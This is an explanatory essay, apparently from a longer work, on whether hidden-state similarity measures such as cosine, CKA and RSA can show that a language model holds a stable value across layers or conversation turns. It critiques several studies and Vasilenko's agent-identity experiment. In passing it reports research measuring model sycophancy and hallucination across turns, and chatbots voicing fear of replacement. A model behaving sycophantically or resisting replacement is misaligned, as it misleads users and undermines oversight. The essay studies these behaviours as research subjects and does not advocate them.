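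The angle also has more influence on the output, at least in late layers. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 144 calendar problems, such as which month comes five months after March. They shifted the final token's hidden state towards the average state for a different answer. This changed the models' preferences mainly in the last third of the layers. In roughly the first two thirds, shifting the state of the starting month or of the number of months was more effective.

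In the late layers, changing only the direction of the final token's state was enough, while changing only its length failed at every layer. Haim and McNamee's explanation is that the model multiplies the final state by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token. A longer state scales up all the scores by the same factor, which makes the model more confident without changing the ranking of the tokens.

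They also compared states at different tokens in Wikipedia text. The angle between two states was unrelated to how much the model's predictions differed at those tokens in early layers, but correlated with it in late layers. The result covers only three models, and calendar arithmetic and encyclopedia text are very different from values. Still, it is a good reason not to average cosine similarity over a whole network, since an angle at layer 30 may be more relevant to what the model writes next than an angle at layer 8.

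### What CKA and RSA compare

Because directions turn between layers, researchers often compare how a layer arranges many texts relative to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed measuring how similar every pair of examples is in each of two representations, and then comparing the two patterns. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, has three steps:

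1. Run n texts through the model and record one state per text at layer A and at layer B.
2. At each layer, compute the similarity of every pair of texts, for example by cosine. This gives a table S with n rows and n columns.
3. Correlate the entries above the diagonal in the two tables.

r = corr(S_A(i, j), S_B(i, j)) over all pairs i < j

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Kornblith and colleagues recommended, uses dot products instead:

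1. Put the states at layer A in a matrix X and those at layer B in a matrix Y, with one row per text, and subtract each column's mean.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which hold the dot products between every pair of texts.
3. Treat each table as one long vector and take the cosine of the two:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the states at a layer, or multiplying them by the same number, leaves it unchanged. This makes CKA useful for comparing layers, where the same information may appear in new directions, but the score therefore contains no information about any particular direction.

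A small example shows what this implies for a single value. Take four texts that combine two topics with the presence or absence of the value. At layer A, their states are (±3, ±1), where the first coordinate marks the topic and the second marks the value. Layer B could treat the value in three ways:

| What happens to the value at layer B | States at layer B | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | (±3, ±1) | 1 | 1 |
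| It disappears | (±3, 0) | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Its sign is reversed | (±3, ∓1) | 1 | 1 |

The topic accounts for nine times as much variance as the value, so erasing the value hardly lowers either score. Reversing its sign changes neither score, because each pair of texts is exactly as similar as before. The reversal may be harmless if later layers use the coordinate with the opposite sign, and it may change the model's behaviour if they don't, but the scores are the same in either case. Both scores are more informative if the texts match in topic and wording and differ only in the value, because little else can then affect the pattern of similarities.

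These measures can support stronger conclusions when researchers have suitable cases for comparison. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six transformer programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sorted the numbers and two counted them. The researchers generated 100 variants of each program that worked the same way inside, then tested whether representation similarity could tell one program's variants from another's. The score is high when similarity can't tell them apart. It averaged 0.43 among the different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, while variants of the same program scored significantly higher. Similarity is evidence about mechanism here only because the researchers had models they knew shared a mechanism. Nobody has a comparable set of models known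 to hold the same value.

### How these measures fail

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding et al., 2021) tested similarity measures against changes that should matter. One test deleted important directions from a representation, and another checked whether a measure tracked how well networks performed on unfamiliar data. CKA often did poorly. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of states onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance, was more consistent. The finding about deleted directions is a warning against using similarity as evidence that a value persists, because a value may well occupy a direction with little variance.

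Davari and colleagues reported in 2022 that CKA is sensitive to outliers, and that one can change it substantially while barely changing a model's behaviour. Suppose the arrangement of 1,000 texts at one layer is unrelated to their arrangement at another, and both arrangements are spread evenly over 100 directions. CKA is then about 0.09. If one text instead lies 20 times as far from the average as the others at both layers, in a direction of its own, CKA rises to about 0.94. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes measures that use only the order of the distances between texts, so the most that outliers can change the score depends on what proportion of the texts they make up.

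CKA also reflects the residual connection. If every layer adds an equally large update that is uncorrelated with the others, the CKA between layer l and a later layer m is l/m. Layers 16 and 32 then score 0.5, and layers 28 and 32 score 0.88. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use this idealised case as a reference for sixteen language models. Their measure, effective depth, equals one divided by the mean CKA over all pairs of layers. The reference case has a mean CKA just above 0.5, and fifteen of the sixteen models had a higher mean, mainly because their layers' updates were correlated.

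Gahtan and colleagues also ran the measurement on untrained networks with random weights. When their results are converted to mean CKA, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.9 untrained and 0.7 trained, while Qwen3.5-9B scored about 0.7 untrained and 0.9 trained. Training made almost no difference to the score of OLMo-2-13B. An untrained network cannot have acquired values from training data, so high CKA across layers is possible without such values.

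How results are presented can add to the impression of stability. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) examined thirteen models and found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent as adjacent layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8. But most layer pairs are non-adjacent. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, has 48 layers, which form 47 adjacent pairs and 1,081 non-adjacent pairs. Its ratio of 4.35 means that at most about a fifth of its non-adjacent pairs reached the threshold.

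### Calibrating for width and depth

Even unrelated representations can have a high CKA if it is computed on too few texts. For two unrelated sets of states whose d coordinates vary independently and equally, the expected score with n texts is about d/(n + d). With 4,096 coordinates and 200 texts, that is about 0.95. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the score, but the researcher still has to find out by how much.

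*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes a width confounder, in which models with wider hidden states get higher similarity scores, and a depth confounder. Researchers who compare two models often score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the maximum of so many scores tends to be high by chance.

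Their correction compares the observed score with scores from shuffled data:

1. Calculate the observed score s.
2. Shuffle the texts in one of the two sets, so that each state is matched with a state from a random text, and calculate the score again. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s. For a 5 percent significance level, the threshold τ is the score 95 percent of the way up the list. With 200 shuffles, that is the 191st of 201 scores.
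4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

If the similarity s is 0.85 and the threshold τ is 0.80, the calibrated score is only 0.25. When the reported figure is a maximum over layers, each shuffle must apply to all the layers at once, and τ must be calculated from the maximum over layers in each shuffle.

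Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which had done well in the 2021 tests, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure of how many nearest neighbours an image and its caption share. More capable language models still matched vision models more closely in which items they placed near each other, but the evidence for a shared overall geometry mostly disappeared.

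For two layers of the same model, this correction solves only part of the problem. Shuffling tests whether the layers' states are related at all, and nearly any two layers would pass because a model computes each layer from the one before and carries the residual stream forward. A stricter test would shuffle texts only within the same topic, so the baseline includes similarity due to topic. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data require restricted shuffles of this kind.

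### How well hidden states match behaviour

Similarity across layers would be a better guide to models' priorities if the geometry of their hidden states closely matched their behaviour. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested this match for word meanings in eight models, using 5,000 nouns and more than 17.5 million trials. In one task, a model was given a word and chose the two most related words from a list of 16. In the other, it freely named five associations. The researchers calculated how similarly the model treated each pair of words, then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare these similarities with those between the words' centred hidden states at each layer.

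The correlation, averaged over models, layers and prompts, was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The forced-choice correlation means that one pattern accounts for about 18 percent of the variance in the other. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the weaker result for free association to sparse data, since any two words share few answers when the vocabulary is open.

The layer that best matched forced choice depended on how the researchers obtained the hidden states. When they averaged a word's states over 50 ordinary sentences, the match peaked about 72 percent of the way through the network. When they used a prompt that focused on the word, it peaked at about 30 percent. Anyone who claims that a particular layer encodes a model's behaviour should therefore check whether another prompt points to the same layer.

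A model's hidden-state geometry correlated more strongly with the average geometry of the other seven models (0.74) than with the model's own choices. Much of what these measures pick up is apparently common to language models in general. A priority that distinguishes one model from another would have to show up in the part of the geometry that models don't share. Word associations also involve no conflict between priorities. Because the study is correlational, it doesn't show whether the geometry produces the choices.

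### Testing for a value layer by layer

A more useful test is to fit a separate readout for the value at each layer and check it on new texts whose topics and wording did not appear in the fitting data. The accuracy at each layer then shows where the value is readable, even if its direction changes. Applying each layer's readout to the other layers gives information that a cosine between directions can't. If every layer's own readout works but readouts from distant layers fail there, the encoding has changed while the information remains. If a readout from layer 15 still works at layer 25, the original encoding has survived, even if a newly fitted direction looks quite different.

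The layer at which researchers fit a direction also matters. *Geometric Evolution Maps* warns that a direction taken where the concept is still forming may not have settled. If a readout fails at a layer, that layer may still contain the information in a form the readout can't use. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested five families of concepts in Gemma-2-2B by applying the model's output matrix to the states at each of its 26 layers. This method recovered nothing in layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. But for one family, sequences, a nonlinear readout detected the information at layer 1.

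Readouts can also show that a change does not last. In *Stories in Space* (2026), researchers steered a model's representation of happiness at one layer, and probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers. Detecting this requires readouts at later layers, because a small change along one direction could appear and disappear with almost no effect on the cosine similarity of whole states.

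A value doesn't have to be readable at every layer. A model might need most of its layers to detect that honesty and politeness conflict in a request, and only then represent which should take priority. Failing to read the value at layer 5 would then not be evidence against it, provided that later layers represent it reliably and the model uses it in its reply.

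## Does similarity across turns show that a value persists through a conversation?

High similarity between turns is weak evidence that a value persists, because the model receives mostly the same input each turn, including the instructions and earlier messages. Even a pattern that persists may depend on that text and disappear in the next conversation.

### What successive turns have in common

A chat model keeps no state between turns, so the software must resend the whole transcript with each new message. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) describes a system that uses this to let users rewrite earlier messages, for example to change the emotional tone of a past conversation. Since the weights don't change during a conversation, anything that persists comes from the text, the weights or both.

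Formatting adds to the overlap. A chat template is the code that turns a list of messages into tokens and adds special markers for the system prompt, the user and the assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the prompt ends with the same marker for the assistant's reply every time. A researcher who records the hidden state at the last prompt token may therefore be comparing the same token at every turn. *As a Language Model* (2026) also reports that switching the template on or off changes how the model talks about itself, and that steering can reproduce the change.

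Style also carries over between turns. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) had models continue existing dialogues and found that they adapted to the style of earlier turns, even distinguishing between the two speakers. Similarity can also stay high when the style changes. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), users ask for the same reply in different tones, and the text embeddings of adjacent versions, which are vectors computed by a separate model, remain very similar. The shared topic can keep these scores high, and it can do the same when the comparison uses hidden states from the model that wrote the replies.

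Turns in a conversation are not independent observations, a problem that *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) addresses for turn-level measures in general. If a score has a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring turns, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, twenty turns provide about as much information about the average score as five independent ones.

### Averages over a growing transcript

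The overlap is greatest when a researcher averages over the whole transcript after each turn. In a model that reads from left to right, adding a new turn leaves the hidden states of earlier tokens unchanged, so the average after ten turns includes all the states in the average after nine.

Suppose the turns are equally long. Let m be the mean of the first nine turns and t the mean of the tenth, with t orthogonal to m and of the same length. The new mean is (9m + t)/10, so

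cos(old mean, new mean) = 9 / √(9² + 1²) = 9 / √82 ≈ 0.994

The tenth turn is orthogonal to m, the mean of the first nine, yet the cosine similarity between m and the mean of all ten is above 0.99. If the tenth turn were the exact opposite of m, the new mean would be 0.8m and the cosine would be exactly 1, the same as if the tenth turn had been identical to m.

The score also rises as the conversation gets longer. If each new turn is orthogonal to the mean of the earlier turns and has the same length as that mean, the similarity is 0.71 at the second turn, 0.97 at the fifth and 0.999 at the twentieth. A plot of these numbers could be mistaken for evidence that the model was settling into a stable identity.

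A long system prompt can also make separate conversations look similar when hidden states are averaged over all tokens. If two conversations share a system prompt that takes up 800 of the 1,000 tokens in each, their full averages have a cosine of 0.94 even when the averages of the remaining tokens are orthogonal, assuming all the component averages have the same norm. Averaging only the tokens of the new turn avoids this direct overlap, but their states still depend on the earlier text because attention carries information forward.

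### The last prompt token and the average reply

Researchers who compare individual turns usually either record the hidden state at the last prompt token, just before the model replies, or average the hidden states over the tokens of the reply.

The last prompt token is better suited to studying what the model is about to do. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses it because the token's hidden state reflects the full system prompt and user message but not the reply. That state also reflects the particular question, so the paper averages similarity scores over many questions.

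Averaging hidden states over the whole reply captures more of what the model has written than using the last token alone. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) looks for the step where an AI agent's work went wrong. With one model and benchmark, averaging over a step's tokens identified the faulty step 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 29.1 percent for the last token.

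For emotions, the result was the opposite. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) grouped texts by their hidden states in a small Llama model and compared the groups with emotion labels. Groups based on the last position scored 0.171 and groups based on the average over the text scored 0.045, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The prompt directed the model's attention to emotion, which probably raised the last position's score.

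Averaging also dilutes a signal that is active in only a few tokens, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out. If honesty matters only in the sentence of a long reply where the model admits a mistake, the average may contain little sign of it. Searching every token for a direction fitted at the last token isn't a reliable alternative. In every case in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), keeping the highest score across all tokens worked worse than reading the last token.

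The choice of which hidden states to compare can decide whether a conversation looks stable. For example, a model might refuse a request about explosives in turn 3 and one about forged passports in turn 8. Its hidden states just before the two refusals might be similar, while its average hidden states over the two replies differ because the topics differ.

### Persistence from the prompt and from the weights

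A system prompt with an instruction to put safety first can keep a model cautious for fifty turns. The instruction is in the model's input at every turn, so the caution may last only as long as the instruction remains there. A disposition carried by the weights would also appear in conversations without the instruction, and claims about a model's own values usually refer to this kind of disposition.

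Most behaviour depends on both the weights and the prompt. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, describe prompts as selecting from a repertoire of personas acquired in training. They tried to remove personas such as "sycophantic" and "impolite" from the weights of six open models, then tested whether newly worded instructions could bring them back. After they applied one existing method to a Llama model, a measure of how much of its old impolite answers it could reproduce fell from 0.219 to 0.042. But the model's score for forgetting the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100, because it gave new impolite answers instead. The prompt had selected a way of responding that was in the weights but that the model would not have shown by default.

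Prompted personas can fade. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tracked word patterns in dialogues of up to about a hundred rounds. As the dialogues went on, patterns typical of the assigned persona became rarer, and those typical of the model without a persona became more common. The default behaviour that returned is more likely than the persona to reflect a disposition in the weights.

### Tests that separate them

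The most direct test is to remove the prompt and keep the conversation. A software fault did this to Paul, an always-on personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and one day began to refer to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the problem to software that included the persona in the system prompt on the first turn but left it out on later ones, while the conversation history remained intact.

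Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault in sessions with one to fifteen automated check-ins before a human message. Without the persona in the system prompt, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, such as the agent treating Paul as a third party. With the persona present on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. Restoring the persona at the human message prevented the failure in all ten sessions where he tried it.

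The conversation history sometimes had the same effect as the persona prompt. When the history included a conversation with a human that was rich in details of the persona, none of 20 sessions showed the split in identity, even though Paul was no longer in the system prompt. Removing the system prompt is therefore not enough to isolate the effect of the weights if the transcript still contains replies in character. Ordinary conversation could also hide the change. When the human message didn't address the agent as Paul, all ten agents without the persona replied normally, then identified themselves as Claude when asked.

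Starting a fresh conversation removes the history as well. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When AI Takes the Couch* with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, which often described their training as a painful past when addressed as therapy clients. In 200 sessions, the models either kept the full history or received each question in a new chat. The researchers counted themes such as punishment, shame and fear of replacement. The theme score in the fresh chats was 96.4 percent of the score with full history, and the overall difference of 0.13 standard deviations was not statistically clear.

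The themes became more frequent from question to question when the transcript was kept, and less frequent across the fresh chats. Framing had a larger effect than conversation history, and therapy questions raised the score by 0.50 standard deviations over a neutral interview. In a separate experiment with an anxiety questionnaire, scores fell in the moderate or severe human range in 80 percent of sessions with a warm style and 96 percent with a cognitive-therapy style. Neutral and boundary-setting styles produced no scores in that range.

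These models seem to tend to talk about training in this way regardless of the transcript, although the questions strongly affect how the tendency shows up. The study didn't record hidden states, and a recurring story about training is not a priority that guides choices. Commercial chatbots also usually have a system prompt from the company, which stays in place when a user starts a new chat.

Researchers can replay another model's transcript to test whether the text alone is enough to produce the same hidden states. They present the replies as if the model under study had written them, then compare its hidden states with those from its own conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that replayed scripts shifted a model's representations much as its own conversation did, while representations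 of generic questions stayed fairly stable. If a replay produces the same states, those states can't be evidence of anything the model developed through its own choices earlier in the conversation.

Changing the topic is useful for a different reason. It keeps the conversation going but removes a major source of similarity between turns.

### The best case for turn-to-turn geometry

Hidden states can carry information about what a model will do next. The study of inoculation prompting concerns models trained with prompts that asked for an unwanted behaviour, so that the behaviour would be less likely to appear without such prompts. The researchers used the similarity between hidden states under different prompts to predict which new prompts would bring the behaviour back. They measured similarity on one set of questions and behaviour on another, so shared question content could not produce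 the correlation between them.

Simhi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about conversations. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) on each of six datasets, two each for refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. They ordered the questions so that each was close in meaning to the one before, and labelled the replies by matching words and phrases. In a manual check of 900 examples, 6.5 percent of the labels were wrong.

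Their measure of persistence, the trace, adds two probabilities:

trace = P(behaviour present, if present last turn) + P(behaviour absent, if absent last turn)

If the previous turn makes no difference, the trace is 1. On one refusal dataset, the models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal and answered 67 percent of the time after an answer, so the trace was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The mean trace over all six datasets was 1.31.

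The angle between a model's average hidden states with and without refusal, measured 85 percent of the way through the network, was 34 to 67 degrees (a cosine of 0.83 to 0.40). For hallucination, the angle was only 6 to 14 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.97).

Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the angle and the trace had the correlation of 0.78 mentioned earlier. The correlation was at least 0.77 within each model, and similar in conversations of 10 and 15 turns. The states also appeared to retain something of the previous turn, because when the behaviour changed, they rotated on average only 77 percent of the way from one behaviour's average to the other's.

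This result is substantial, but several controls limit how much it shows about persistence. The 18 points cluster by type of behaviour, with refusal high on both measures and hallucination low on both, so the correlation comes largely from differences between three kinds of behaviour.

Similar questions in a row can also produce a high trace, even if the history has no influence. A model that refuses every dangerous request and answers every harmless one, whatever came before, will have a trace close to 2 if the requests come in long runs of one kind. Simhi and colleagues addressed this in Llama by comparing replies to the same question after different kinds of turn. Adding their two probabilities for each dataset gives traces of 1.03 to 1.20. For the two refusal datasets, the traces are 1.17 and 1.05, compared with three-model averages of 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. The previous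 turn still had an effect, but apparently a much smaller one than the main figures suggest.

Shuffling the questions lowered the mean trace from 1.31 to 1.06 but barely changed the angles. In Llama, the angle for one refusal dataset was 67 degrees with related questions and 69 degrees with shuffled ones. The model still represented refusing and answering very differently, but its behaviour in one turn now had little effect on its behaviour in the next. A large angle alone therefore does not show that a behaviour will persist.

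A more basic problem is that the trace measures habits that build up within a conversation, whereas a stable value should hold whether or not the model acted on it in the previous turn. A model that refused 90 percent of requests regardless of its history would have a trace of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, the lowest level of persistence on this measure. Simhi and colleagues don't claim to have measured values, and they note that their conversations are synthetic and their evidence correlational.

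### Do models settle into characteristic states?

An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from different starting points. If a model reached the same attractor whatever the topic, that would be a reason to look for a disposition in its weights. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) looks for attractors in 20-turn debates between seven models on 20 topics, such as zoos, the death penalty and free college. Each model debated a copy of itself, and there were also 17 pairings of different models.

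This study analysed text embeddings of the replies, not hidden states, so its geometry describes what the models wrote. Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average embedding, then compared where the debates ended. Debates between copies of the same model started in a shared region and moved towards regions characteristic of each model. The pattern remained when they replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones, repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and used another embedding model.

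The paper's main separation score is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest rival by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The paper treats any score above 1 as separation, and the scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, including shorter debates by an eighth model. But the average squared distance between two sets equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score can never be below 1, and two identical sets would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

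A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is a better measure of how distinct the regions are. It was 0.066 when the researchers grouped endpoints by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. Random relabelling rarely produced such a result, so the models differ, but their regions overlap heavily. By the last turn, replies on different topics had moved closer together for three models and further apart for the other five, so the debates did not generally converge.

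Debating a different model also reduced the distance between two models' endpoints by 23.6 percent on average, with results ranging from −1.3 to 68 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. When another language model rated the replies for conversational traits, Claude Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. Late turns from all the models shared some similarity because the debates generally became friendlier, with average agreement rising from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1.

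These are mostly habits of conversation. The study also tracked stances by having the models rate statements about the topic from 1 to 5 after every turn. With neutral roles, they settled at different levels, Grok 4.1 on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. With assigned roles, the system prompt specified what each debater "intrinsically" believed, but some debaters drifted towards neutrality and some GPT models that began as opponents became more supportive.

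A steady stance on zoos could follow from concern for animals, respect for tradition or a tendency to agree, so even the stance results don't identify a value. Similar embeddings didn't reliably indicate similar stances either. Ko and Geiping report that Grok's debates became similar in the embedding space while the stances remained different.

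## What should a similarity score be compared with?

Researchers who use a similarity score as evidence of a value should compare it with scores from texts that share the topic, format and wording but express the opposite value. Random text and short neutral prompts are easier to use as baselines but less informative, because a long document in the same format can score higher than either, whatever values it expresses. In Vasilenko's experiment with an agent's identity document, the same score looks remarkable against some baselines and ordinary against others.

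### One agent, seven paraphrases and seven other agents

YAR is an AI agent designed to keep its memory and identity across sessions. A 609-word document, mostly in Russian, describes its five core drives, reasoning style, memory, user and commands. Vasilenko compared this document with seven hand-written paraphrases that changed its wording and layout, and with seven documents in the same format for other agents, such as a financial analyst, a legal advisor and a fitness coach. He recorded each document's average hidden state at layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, then repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 9B.

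The YAR original and its seven paraphrases form 28 pairs. Pairing each of these eight versions with each of the other agents' documents gives 56 more. At all three layers of both models, the YAR versions were closer to one another on average than to the other agents' documents.

Vasilenko describes this result as geometric. The word "attractor" in his title suggests a dynamical claim, that successive layers pull the states towards a fixed point, but he says his averages can't establish this. He is less cautious on the project page, where he writes that the document "acts as a set of coordinates in LLM activation space".

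The changes across layers give the dynamical reading mixed support. In Gemma, the YAR versions became more alike, but so did documents in general. The average distance between YAR versions fell from 0.0035 at layer 8 to 0.0027 at layer 24, while their distance to the other agents' documents fell slightly faster, from 0.0107 to 0.0075. In Llama, the YAR versions drew together relative to the others. Their distance from one another was 41 percent of their distance to the other agents' documents at layer 8 and 32 percent at layer 24.

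### How the baseline changes the reading

The paper reports cosine distances, and the table converts those from layer 8 of Llama into similarities. The centroid is the average of the eight YAR versions.

| Comparison | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| YAR versions with one another | 0.0106 | 0.989 |
| Paraphrases of another agent's document with one another | 0.0120 | 0.988 |
| YAR versions with other agents' documents | 0.0260 | 0.974 |
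| Five-sentence summary of YAR with the centroid | 0.248 | 0.752 |
| Scientific paper about YAR with the centroid | 0.216 | 0.784 |
| Scientific paper about protein folding with the centroid | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| Random 88-word excerpts of the YAR document with the centroid | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Neutral prompt with the centroid | 0.839 | 0.161 |

The similarity between paraphrases is 0.989, compared with 0.161 for the neutral prompt, but most of this difference is not evidence of a distinct identity. Documents for entirely different agents score 0.974, so about 98 percent of the rise from 0.161 to 0.989 doesn't depend on which agent the document describes. Paraphrases of another agent's document score 0.988, only 0.001 lower.

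Text length seems to affect similarity a great deal. Short excerpts from YAR's own document are much further from the centroid than full documents about other agents are from the YAR versions. The massive activation at the first token could explain part of this, because it makes up a larger share of the average in a short text. Suppose the first token's state has 300 times the norm of each of the others and is perpendicular to them, and the other tokens all have identical states. The average states of a 1,500-token text and a 10-token text would then have a cosine similarity of 0.23, even though the texts differ only in length.

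Comparing texts of equal length is more informative. The five-sentence, 88-word summary was closer to the centroid than all 30 excerpts of the same length. Content therefore makes a difference, although a fragment from the middle of a document is a weak comparison for a coherent summary of the whole. An 88-word summary of another agent would have been a better test.

Vasilenko interprets the gap between the paper about YAR and the identity document as the difference between knowing about an identity and operating as it. The identity document had a similarity of 0.991 to the centroid, but a high score was almost guaranteed because the centroid is an average that includes this document and seven paraphrases of it. A paper about another AI agent would also have been a closer comparison than one about protein folding.

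### What the experiment's own controls show

To test whether the format explained the result, Vasilenko described three more agents in documents with the same eleven section headings, commands and length as YAR's. Only the agent, its user, its priorities and its reasoning style changed. In both models, the YAR versions were still closer to one another than to these documents.

He estimates that structure accounts for about 15 percent of the effect in Llama, but the share appears to be larger. At layer 16, the YAR versions were 0.0121 apart, and matching the structure reduced the distance to other agents from 0.0329 to 0.0258. Structure therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between the two distances at that layer, and about a quarter at layer 24 by the same calculation. In Gemma, matching the structure made no clear difference at layers 16 and 24.

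The paraphrases of another agent's document test whether the clustering is specific to YAR. Paraphrases of the document for Sigma, a financial analyst agent, were also much closer to one another than to other agents' documents, and Vasilenko accepts that this is a general property of language models. The YAR versions were slightly closer together than Sigma's at all six combinations of model and layer, but the difference was not significant at layers 8 and 16 of Llama. He reports that Sigma's document is 146 words long, about a quarter of YAR's length, so length may explain the difference.

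The effect disappeared when Vasilenko used the last token of each document instead of the average. At layer 8 of Llama, the similarity was 0.766 among YAR versions and 0.762 between YAR and other agents. He attributes this to the last token's state mainly reflecting what text is likely to come next. That is plausible, but the state from which a model begins its reply is also a last-token state. It would be more informative to put each document in the system prompt, ask the same question every time, and compare the states just before the reply.

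A small steering test is the only evidence about behaviour. Vasilenko subtracted the average hidden state for the other agents' documents from the average for the YAR versions. He added the result to Llama's hidden states at layer 24 while the model answered five questions without a system prompt, then scored each answer for five features, such as continuity of memory and references to the agent's drives. The average score was 1.40 out of 5 without steering, 1.80 with the weakest steering, and 2.00 with the full document in the system prompt.

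With five questions and five features, those averages correspond to 7, 9 and 10 hits out of 25. The whole gain came from continuity of memory, which rose from three answers to five, and one of the questions asked what the model remembered from past conversations. Stronger steering gave no gain or lowered the score. The test did not compare steering with a random direction of the same strength, so the two extra hits could be a side effect of disturbing the model. Vasilenko calls the result exploratory.

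In two models, paraphrases of one document still have more similar average states than documents about different agents, and the format does not fully explain the difference. This is a finding about the content of documents. YAR's paraphrases share its user, subject matter and memory system as well as its drives, and no control changes only the drives.

### Fifteen documents are not 84 observations

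The paper reports a p-value of 4.6 × 10⁻²⁸ for layer 8 of Llama, but the test treats the 84 distances as independent when they come from only 15 documents. Each YAR version appears in 14 pairs and each of the other documents in eight, so one oddly written document shifts many distances.

A permutation test can handle this by relabelling whole documents. It asks how often a random choice of eight "YAR versions" produces a difference as large as the real one. The number of ways to choose eight documents out of 15 is

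15! / (8! × 7!) = 6,435

The real grouping is one of 6,435 possible groupings, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6,435, or about 0.00016. The paper reports a value below 0.0001 because none of 10,000 random permutations exceeded the observed difference. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that a test of every permutation could never give zero, and that sampling only some of them can't justify a lower value than the full test could give. The discrepancy is larger for the three structurally matched documents. Together with the eight YAR versions, they allow only 165 groupings, so the minimum is about 0.006, but the paper again reports a value below 0.0001.

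The reported effect sizes are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, so they depend on which standard deviation is used. The paper's figure of 1.91 for layer 8 matches a calculation using the standard deviation of all 84 distances together. The usual formula uses the standard deviation within each group and gives about 4.4.

This affects Vasilenko's conclusion that truncation amplified the effect. When he cut the documents to their first 512 tokens, d rose to 3.09. But with 28 and 56 pairs, dividing by the overall standard deviation can't give a d above 2.11, so the values before and after truncation must come from different formulas. With the usual formula, truncation lowered d from about 4.4 to 3.09. The gap between the average distances also narrowed, from 0.0154 to 0.0107.

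None of this overturns the main result. At layer 8 of Llama, every pair of YAR versions was closer than every pair that included another agent, and a p-value of 0.00016 would still be far below the paper's threshold of 0.0167. The greater limitation is that the main experiment uses paraphrases of only one agent's document. Adding more paraphrases of YAR could make the p-value smaller, but would not show whether the result holds for other agents. A general claim about identity documents requires many agents, each with its own paraphrases, and a test that treats each agent, rather than each pair, as one observation.

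### A ladder of baselines

For a claim about values, each baseline should rule out another ordinary explanation for a high score. The first five baselines in the table are comparison texts, in roughly increasing order of difficulty. The last two change the labels or the model.

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random text of the same length | The model's states are all similar | Format, topic and wording |
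| Same format, different content | Headings, commands and layout | Topic and wording |
| Same topic, without the value | Subject matter | Wording |
| Same wording, opposite value | Shared vocabulary and sentence structure | Whether the effect is specific to this value |
| Paraphrases of a rival value | Any set of paraphrases would cluster this tightly | Whether the value guides choices |
| Shuffled labels | Chance, and searching through many layers or measures | Anything that always accompanies the value |
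| Untrained model | Architecture and shared tokens, without any learning | Whether the model learned the value or only the topic |

Random text mainly corrects for anisotropy. It has to match the target in length, or the comparison may measure length instead.

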